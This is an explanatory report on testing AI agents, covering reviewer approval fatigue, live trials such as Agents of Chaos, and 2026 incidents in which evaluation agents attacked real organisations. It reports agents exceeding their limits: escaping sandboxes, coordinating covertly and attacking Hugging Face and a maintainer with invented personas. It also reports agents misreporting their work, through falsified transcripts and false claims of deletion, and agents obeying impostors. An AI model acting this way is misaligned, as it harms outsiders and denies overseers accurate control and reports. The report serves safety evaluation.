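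Simulations could still be useful if they showed which scenarios people find difficult. Bean and colleagues tested this by regressing the real users' scores on the simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated users is also 10 points easier for people. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated results did not help predict the real ones. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are uncertain, but they are far from 1.

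A model's score on exam questions did not predict how well people did when using it, either. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a topic correctly, but fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. A company that relies on simulated customers therefore needs to run at least some of the same scenarios with real customers.

### People outside the conversation

Ibrahim and colleagues separate harm to the user from harm that the user causes to others, on purpose or by accident. For example, someone might plan an attack with a model's help, or a manager might trust a model's biased judgement and reject a good applicant without intending harm. The applicant cannot correct the model and may never learn that the manager used one.

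User satisfaction or reviewer approval is not evidence that the other people affected by a system are safe, so a test has to measure what happens to them separately. In the loan experiment, these people were the applicants, and in the hospital experiment, they were the patients whose treatment cost money.

The effects can also be indirect. If a medical chatbot sent many healthy people to hospital, other patients would wait longer. Bean and colleagues found no significant evidence that the models made participants rate their cases as more urgent, but they recommend monitoring this as more people use such tools.

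People affected by an agent's action are most exposed when nobody can undo it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 8,000 of them (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude judged each action without seeing the rest of the run, and some of the actions may have been simulated. The reviewer of an irreversible action may be the last person who can protect someone outside the conversation.

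### Why reviewers approve too much

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against one's own correct judgement. An engineer might know that a server is slow because of a scheduled backup, but still approve a restart because an agent recommends it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites experiments on automation bias from the late 1990s and later work on complacency, in which people with a high workload monitor a system least carefully when they trust it most. The paper also draws on an engineering tradition that treats human error as a symptom of the whole system's design. On that view, telling the engineer to concentrate would do little to prevent mistakes if she has 300 requests to review.

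Approval fatigue sets in when people review so many harmless requests that they stop reading them closely. Shorter shifts would help with this, but not necessarily with automation bias, because even a rested reviewer can trust the system too much.

Reviewers who start from an AI system's analysis may also overlook what it left out. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on safety engineering, describes four mechanisms by which AI output can weaken a person's reasoning about hazards, and argues that their effects multiply. As a hypothetical example, if each mechanism reduced the number of hazards a reviewer found by 10%, she would find about 66% (0.9⁴) of the hazards she would otherwise have found.

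Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are consistent with approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they do object when they have something substantial to consider.

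Many users also turn off approval requests. In August, Anthropic reported that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. If a company tests an agent with manual approval, users who turn it off are running a system that the company has not tested.

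### When users interrupt an agent

A user who no longer approves each action may still watch the agent and step in. In its February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops.

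Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a news site, emphasised how small the increase in interruptions was compared with the freedom users gave the agent. The data do not show how many turns needed an interruption, so we cannot tell which interpretation is right. The reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. According to Claude's classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow or doing too much.

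The most complex tasks had the least human supervision. On Anthropic's platform for developers, some form of human involvement was visible for 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex ones. Claude partly compensated by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but this helps only if the agent detects that it is unsure.

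Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to supervise AI. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews about how AI was changing their work. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* describes the worry that people need technical skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by relying on it. This is evidence of concern, not of a measured decline in skill. To detect a decline, a company would have to test the same reviewers without AI help over a period of months.

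### An experiment with planted errors

Planting an error shows whether people are reading what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked with Claude Code in a special environment. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Approving the request did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

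Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. About 17% stopped it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a model that allows or blocks actions, blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length.

The study may underestimate how careful people are with their own projects, where a deleted file would matter to them. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to run it, since it used the results to justify making the classifier the default instead of manual approval. In a blog post that reuses Anthropic's title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not keep people safe. But he notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

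Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose between the two modes themselves, and those who kept manual approval may have had riskier projects.

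### How many reviewers a company needs

Suppose the server company grows to 40 agents, and each asks for approval 15 times an hour. That makes 600 requests an hour. At two minutes each, they take 1,200 minutes, so the company needs 20 reviewers who do nothing else. In general, for *a* agents that each make *r* requests an hour, with *t* minutes per review, the number of reviewers is

*n* = *art*/60.

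A sorting rule that sends people only 5% of requests would leave 30 an hour, which is exactly an hour's work for one reviewer. One reviewer would be too few in practice, because requests arrive irregularly and a reviewer with no spare time never catches up after a busy spell. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and review times, one reviewer who received 24 requests an hour would take ten minutes on average to answer each, including the wait. Two reviewers who received 30 an hour between them would take under three minutes.

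The company would save 18 or 19 salaries, but its safety would now depend mainly on the rule. Let *s* be the share of harmful requests that the rule lets through without review, and *h* the share that reviewers miss among those they see. The share that goes ahead is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*h*.

Suppose 1% of the 600 hourly requests are harmful, which is six an hour. For the rule, the table uses a miss rate of 17%, which Anthropic reported for an early version of its classifier on 52 real overstepping actions. For reviewers, it uses 10% for a careful one and 86% for a tired one, the same rate as the testers.

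| Arrangement | Harmful actions per hour |
|---|---|
| Careful reviewers see every request | 0.6 |
| Tired reviewers see every request | 5.2 |
| A careful reviewer sees what the rule flags | 1.5 |
| A tired reviewer sees what the rule flags | 5.3 |
| A careful reviewer sees a random 5% | 5.7 |

The sorting rule is worse than careful review of every request, but much better than tired review of every request, provided that the reviewer reads the ones it flags. She may find this easier than before because she would have more reason to expect a problem: about five of her 30 requests would be harmful, compared with one in a hundred without sorting. If the rule blocked everything it flagged, only one harmful action an hour would go ahead, but it would also block about 25 harmless ones.

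These results depend on the assumed 17%. A rule that missed half of the harmful requests would let three an hour through without a reviewer seeing them, so hiring better reviewers would not help.

### When a person and an imperfect AI are safer together

An AI system that makes many mistakes can still improve safety if it and a person catch each other's mistakes. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses this argument against LabSafety Bench, a test of whether models recognise laboratory hazards. The benchmark's developers considered current models unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that people miss hazards too, so models should be judged by how much safer a laboratory becomes when they are added.

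If a person misses 20% of hazards and a model misses 30%, and their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3). If the person is tired and misses half, adding the model cuts the share of hazards missed from 50% to 15%. Radpour expects the errors to differ because a model does not get tired or grow used to bad practice. These figures are projections, but he also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

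The gain shrinks as errors become correlated. If *h* and *a* are the miss rates of the person and the AI, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both miss a hazard is

*ha* + ρ√(*h*(1 − *h*)*a*(1 − *a*)).

Suppose a person misses 20% of problems and an AI misses 30%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same problem 6% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their misses raises this to 11.5%. If the AI misses everything the person misses, the rate is 20%, the same as for the person alone.

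The person may also become less careful because the AI is there. If she relies entirely on the model, the pair misses 30% of hazards, compared with the 20% she would have missed alone. If their errors are independent, the pair does no better than she originally did alone once her own miss rate reaches 67% (0.2/0.3). Radpour calls uncritical deference to wrong AI output the most dangerous case, but argues that when a system only advises or audits, its errors remain largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention.

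Anthropic's planted commands allow a rough check of this claim, because the company reported how often people and the classifier disagreed, and the remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5.2% of those it missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped the same share of both. A difference this large would occur by chance about once in 200 such experiments, although the uncertainty is greater if many testers saw the same command. Some of the commands that the classifier missed probably looked harmless to testers too. If the testers never saw the classifier's output, as the comparison implies, they can't have been deferring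 to it.

The correlation was weak, and adding the classifier to human review would still have cut missed commands from 910 to 110. This supports Radpour's main point that an imperfect system can make a fallible person much safer. Adding human review to the classifier would have cut misses only from 116 to 110. A company that already has a good automated check therefore cannot assume that a human approval step adds much.

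Two checks make independent enough mistakes to justify having both if the second catches a useful share of the errors that the first misses. A company can measure that share by planting errors, selecting those that the AI missed, and counting how many its reviewers catch. It should run this test under normal workloads, because a reviewer who catches 17% of these errors early in a session may catch 5% later.

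The person's judgement and the AI's are more likely to be independent if she records hers before seeing the AI's, so that its analysis does not anchor hers, and if the two use different evidence. Either one must also be able to stop the action, because a correct warning is useless if the other can ignore it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* likewise treats complementary strengths as something designers have to create rather than assume.

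Radpour's calculation leaves out the time reviewers spend on false alarms, which he regards as a nuisance compared with a missed hazard. If a more sensitive rule sent the server company's reviewer 60 requests an hour instead of 30, she would have one minute for each and might miss more of the harmful ones.

In the server collapse, a sorting rule that assessed each restart separately would make the same mistake as the engineer, even if neither decision was based on the other. A display of the total load and the number of servers still running would give the engineer a reason to refuse a restart.

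## Live trials with people and long-running agents

In a live trial, real people interact with working agents for days or weeks, and researchers record what happens. The researchers fix less in advance than in most of the studies so far, where they decided who would take part, what each participant wanted and when the test would end.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial, run in February 2026 with six agents and twenty AI researchers. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, messaging channels, a schedule and a memory that lasts between conversations. They ran around the clock on isolated virtual machines, had email accounts, and talked to people and each other on the chat service Discord. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis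 and Quinn) used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and the other two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6.

For two weeks, the researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. The setup made this easier than it should have been. OpenClaw's security advice is that its agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not be able to reach them through channels like Discord. Shapira and colleagues did not follow this advice, and they call their system homebrewed. Still, any agent that reads email receives messages from strangers, so the trial is relevant to more careful setups too.

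The agents were also less autonomous than this description suggests, because people initiated most of their actions. OpenClaw prompts an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, and it can run jobs at set times, but these jobs often failed until an upgrade on 10 February. Even after that, agents rarely scheduled work unless their owner told them to. A simple instruction to check email and respond when appropriate took several days to get right, because the agent kept replying to emails it had already answered. The trial is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to people than of what they do when left alone.

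### Owners, non-owners and providers

The *owner* of an agent sets it up, controls the machine it runs on and can change or withdraw its permissions. A *non-owner* is anyone else who deals with the agent. The *provider* is the company that supplies the model.

Providers can affect an agent's work without the owner knowing. When a researcher asked the agent Quinn about the prison sentence of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, the answer broke off with an "unknown error". A question about censorship in language models failed the same way. Shapira and colleagues attribute both failures to the provider. The error message alone does not prove this, but the repeated failures on politically sensitive topics support it.

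An agent can tell owners from non-owners only by what it sees, and a display name does not prove authority. Discord users can change their display names but not their account IDs. When a non-owner took the name of the agent Ash's owner in a channel they had already used, Ash noticed the wrong ID and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation, it accepted the same impostor as its owner. It then deleted its own memory and configuration files and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

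Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. A tester who checked only the first channel would have concluded that Ash verifies identity. At the server company, an agent with this weakness might refuse someone posing as an engineer and later obey the same person.

### Failures that needed time, memory or other people

The agents did most of what non-owners asked, as long as the request did not look harmful. Doug and Mira listed, moved and disclosed files for a researcher who had no authority over them. Ash gave another researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the text of nine of them. Jarvis refused to reveal a social security number when someone asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email that contained it. Jarvis would have passed a static test that contained only the direct question.

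In another case, an agent named Ash did serious damage while trying to help. Someone other than its owner told Ash a made-up password as a secret, then asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after a long exchange it proposed resetting its whole email setup, asked her twice to confirm, and went ahead. The reset cut off Ash's access to its own mail, and its owner had to reinstall the software. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could have suggested that she change the password instead.

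Ash also reported that the secret was gone, but the reset had only affected the local machine, and the owner could still see the email on the provider's website. After Ash published a post that named six researchers without their consent, one of them demanded that it delete what it knew about him. Ash removed the names from its memory files and said the record was gone, although the current conversation still contained them. It also announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but it had no way to ignore messages and answered each new person who wrote. A grader who relied on Ash's own account would have wrongly concluded that it had deleted the secret and the names and had stopped responding.

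A non-owner also told two agents, Ash and Flux, to reply to each other's messages and always add a question. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The later edition corrects the duration to about one hour, after which the agents ended the exchange themselves. Even on the first account, token use would have been trivial, at fewer than 300 an hour.

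The correction shows how easily people misread what agents are doing. The researchers had designed this test after an owner shut Flux down because it seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation. In fact, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. The programs that agents left running were a more lasting problem. When asked to monitor a file, Ash started two background programs with no stopping point and reported that the setup was complete. These programs would use few resources at first, but an owner who did not know about them would have no reason to stop them.

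Unsafe practices could also pass from one agent to another. Ash helped a non-owner write a set of rules for the chat server and saved a link to them in its memory, although the non-owner could still edit the document. When new instructions appeared in the document, Ash refused about half the time, but eventually complied in every case after the non-owner reworded them. Ash removed people from the server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to Jarvis without being asked.

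This case shows how a bad instruction can reach a second agent, but Shapira and colleagues do not report that Jarvis acted on the rules. The same openness was useful elsewhere, when Doug taught Mira how to download research papers and the two worked out why Doug's method failed on Mira's machine. An owner who blocked all advice between agents would also block this kind of help.

### Where the agents held firm

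The paper also describes five attempts that agents resisted. Most of these successes have a weakness that is visible only in what happened before or after the attempt.

| What someone asked for | What the agents did | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spread a harmful message to other agents | One agent refused every version | The researchers warn that other wordings might work |
| Send an email with a forged sender | Ash refused, even when told it was an exercise | The next day, Ash gave a non-owner the list of 124 emails |
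| Change a bank account number in stored emails | Jarvis refused | Jarvis had already disclosed the contents of those emails |
| Stop trusting the owner's accounts because a thief had taken them | Doug and Mira refused | They asked one of the suspect accounts to confirm that it was genuine |
| Move a file for a non-owner | Doug refused and warned Mira | Mira had already complied |

The fourth case would pass any test graded only on the outcome, since neither agent believed the false message about a thief. But a thief who had really stolen the owner's Discord account would have given the same reassuring answer. Doug and Mira then took each other's agreement as confirmation, although they used the same model and relied on the same Discord account.

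In the last case, Mira thanked Doug for the warning and promised not to comply with such requests again. The researchers found no lasting record of this in Mira's memory files, so it is unknown whether Mira retained the lesson after the conversation. Only repeating the request some days later could have settled this.

### What one failure can prove

Shapira and colleagues argue that a single counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, while showing that it is robust takes extensive evidence. This is correct. If Ash obeyed an impostor once, for example, then agents like it do not always recognise their owner. Exploratory trials are therefore a good way to find problems that nobody has thought to test for, though this study did not aim to measure how often agents fail.

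However, a reader who learns only that someone found a counterexample learns little about the failure rate, especially when many people were looking for one. Suppose twenty researchers each make ten independent attempts to cause the same failure. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If the chance is 1%, the probability of at least one success is still 87%, and at 0.1% it is 18%.

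We also can't get a rate by comparing the eleven main cases with the five in which agents resisted, because Shapira and colleagues chose the cases as representative examples and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. One of the eleven, in which Doug taught Mira to download papers, was not a failure.

The trial does not show which model is safer either. Agents with Kimi K2.5 appear in nine of the ten failures, and agents with Claude Opus 4.6 in only two. But the two groups had different owners and ran on different servers, and one agent, Ash, appears in more than half of the failures. Ash may have been a weaker agent, or the researchers may have spent more time attacking it.

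The causes are uncertain for the same reason. Shapira and colleagues suggest that such agents lack a reliable representation of whom they serve and of their own limits. They also argue that some failures are more fundamental than poor setup, because a language model receives instructions and ordinary data as the same kind of text. Both explanations fit the cases. To test them, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for instance by repeating the impersonation with and without a check of the account's ID. They would need the same experiment to find out whether newer models make the same mistakes.

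### Agents that bargain for their owners

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a week-long market in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Nobody was trying to make the agents fail. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell and how to negotiate. The agents then made offers to each other on Slack and closed deals without asking anyone. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

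Alongside this real market, Anthropic ran three others with the same people. In two of the four, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Because the models were assigned at random, Project Deal is an experiment as well as a live trial, and it can measure the effect of the model, which *Agents of Chaos* could at best have suggested.

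For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, the weaker model, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

Employees barely noticed the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku an average of 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, without knowing which was which. Of these, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The comparison is too small to show that people cannot tell the difference, because the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred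 the same model's results. These numbers are compatible with a moderate preference for Opus.

Safety testers cannot detect the loss from any single negotiation. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. A grader who read only Haiku's conversation would have seen two agents agree on a price. A loss of $2.50 per deal would add up to $250 over a hundred deals.

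Some agents also got facts wrong. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a story about moving into a new home. An approval step might have caught both errors, and Anthropic says its choice to omit one does not reflect how companies should deploy agents. The participants were volunteers from one company with $100 each to spend, and all the agents were versions of Claude. A market with strangers, larger sums and agents from rival companies could go much worse.

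### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, much as people do on Reddit. Ash used its account there to publish its own version of the incident with the secret. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password, although the password's owner had asked for the deletion.

*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports more than 2.8 million registered agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Since there were far more agents than posts, over a million agents had probably never posted.

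*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) examined how agents share risky instructions. According to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), the study found language that encourages action in 18.4% of posts, and potentially risky posts drew significantly more replies that enforced norms. Encouraging action is not harmful in itself, since a post that recommends making backups does it too. The replies are a hopeful sign, but they do not show that agents that read a risky post ignored its advice.

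The share of posts that are risky is also a poor measure of how many agents see them. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. If attention is distributed as unequally as upvotes, one risky post near the top could matter more than thousands that no agent reads.

It is unclear how much of this behaviour comes from the agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes more cautiously that the site limits human participation only in its interface. A person can still tell an agent what to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) argues that without a way to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour, nobody can know whether the agents' communities formed by themselves or people controlling many accounts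 created them.

*The Moltbook Illusion* proposes to separate the two partly by rhythm. An agent that acts on OpenClaw's regular prompts should post at fairly even intervals, while a person may step in at any time. The measure is the coefficient of variation,

CoV = σ/μ,

where μ is the average time between an agent's posts and σ is the standard deviation. If an agent posts every four hours on average with a standard deviation of one hour, its CoV is 0.25. The study treats values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous scheduling.

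This is useful evidence about timing, but it cannot show who chose the content. An owner could write an agent's opinions into its instructions and let it post them on a regular schedule. Conversely, if an autonomous agent's scheduled jobs keep failing, as they did in the first days of *Agents of Chaos*, its posts will be irregular and a person will seem to be steering it.

The archive of Moltbook posts is also useful to testers because it contains attempts to manipulate agents that appeared on a public site, whereas most benchmarks use attempts that researchers invented. A tester could give the same posts to an agent in a sandbox and see what it does, knowing exactly what instructions the agent had and who wrote those instructions.

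## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

Incident reports describe failures that nobody planned as experiments, so they can reveal what existing tests missed, although the organisation that ran the system often writes the report. The most detailed reports appeared between July and October 2026. They describe agents that attacked real organisations or people while OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, were measuring the agents' hacking skills. In these exercises, an agent must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag.

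Attackers can also exploit groups of agents. Anderson recounts a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group used Claude for espionage by splitting harmful work into harmless-looking parts for separate agents.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Each agent had its own sandbox and should have had no contact with the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a service that supplied them all with software. By 13 July, they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

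These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three researchers work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that the models ran without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review it uses in its products. Anderson adds that the company deliberately switched off monitoring and used models that refused less often.

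Some tasks were impossible because they required the agent to exploit a software flaw that nobody could exploit. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They soon worked out how to produce the flags, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

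Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the rest. Some also cited each other's behaviour. Anderson quotes one that reasoned it should continue the attack because of "peers doing it". At least one agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part, according to the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong.

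The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Such passages could mislead even a grader who reads the whole transcript.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem:

- In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other, at first to ask for a missing file. Around 26 May, an internal team saw some of this activity and some unauthorised internet access.
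- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of the shared service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July.

The agents had a new message board the next day. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. As in the hidden-profile experiments, some employees had the decisive facts, but the organisation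 did not put them together.

### AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI found its own incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to its *Incident Report* of August 2026, the institute had run seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
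|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

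AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive by giving the agents internet access, switching off the developers' cyber classifiers and not telling the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

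Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 11% to 35%. However, one agent left public offers to cooperate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one agent's sustained effort. The runs therefore provide less information than 43 independent trials would.

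### How Anthropic's three models responded

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of these runs. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

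In September, Anthropic published a longer analysis based partly on replays. In a replay, researchers stop a recorded run at a chosen point, change something in the model's context and let the run continue. They repeat this many times, which lets them run controlled experiments on an incident that happened only once.

| Model | Response to signs that the target was real | Result of the replays |
|---|---|---|
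| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised this in all four runs but continued | Attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised it |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered it, then concluded that the internet was simulated | Abandoned its original route only after an unambiguous statement that the target was real |
| Internal research model | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped | Continued in most replays |

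In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better, since only the newest of the three had stopped. The replays weaken this evidence, because that model might well have continued if the run had gone slightly differently. The models also faced different scenarios, so the incidents are not a fair comparison between them.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. At first, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now describes the faults as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

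The clearest evidence of bias came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time. The copies classified 79% of these results as evidence of a real system, while the original model clearly did so after only about 1% of its actions during the incident. This comparison overstates the difference, because the copies had to answer the question and the original model did not. But when researchers paused the original run and asked directly, the rate at which Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems also fell, from a peak of about 88% just after it committed to its plan to almost zero later.

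A static test would probably have found that Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. It would also have overestimated how well the model follows instructions. The model stopped in 90% of replays when researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the task's scope immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action. A prompt that states a rule and asks for one answer resembles the first condition, while an agent working for ten hours is usually closer to the second.

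### What the October investigations added

On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI published separate studies of the AISI incident. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports the main results of Anthropic's replays. In replays that began just before the attack, Mythos 5 went ahead with it 83% of the time. When researchers first edited the model's notes to warn that it could harm real people, the rate fell to 13%. Once the attack had started, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this only to 5%.

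The replays started after Mythos 5 had already failed by the intended methods and found another target, so the 83% does not estimate how often it attacks people. The replays are more useful for comparing models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models attacked in 0% to 13% of replays from a similar point.

AISI found warnings less effective. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, it repeatedly edited the summary of the model's earlier work to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the attack rate did not fall. The two teams worded their warnings differently and may have inserted them at different stages, so both results could be right. Until someone establishes which warnings work, a company should not rely on a warning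 to stop an agent.

AISI's experiments also weaken the excuse that the model thought its targets were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, and they found similar results in models from other providers. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the environment as simulated.

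This advice is sensible when the rules of the exercise clearly prohibit the action. Without such rules, attacking a simulated target may be what the tester asked for, and the result is weak evidence of how the model would treat real people.

Newer models did better in simulated versions of these incidents. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of one such test, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic suggested that the rates were lower because changes in training had reduced biased reasoning, but the newer models may instead be better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree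 about which explanation is right. The lower rates therefore don't yet show that the newer models would be safer in a real system.

### Misconfiguration and missing safeguards

Many of these failures would not have happened without a mistake by the testers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that one outside partner built all the tests behind Anthropic's incidents, and argues that the problem lies in the supply of evaluations rather than in several independent model failures. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

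Misconfiguration cannot fully explain the incidents, though. AISI allowed internet access on purpose, and OpenAI's agents broke through the controls meant to keep them off the internet. In Anthropic's recreation, models also behaved differently under the same faulty conditions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats alignment failures as a contributing cause alongside weak containment. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident, which CyberScoop summarises as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

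Nothing blocked the agents because safeguards were missing, but this does not explain why the agents tried. Anthropic later found that the cyber classifiers of its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, and that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. One new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. OpenAI says that its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack. Both companies knew what to look for when they made these assessments, so the assessments may overestimate how well the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure.

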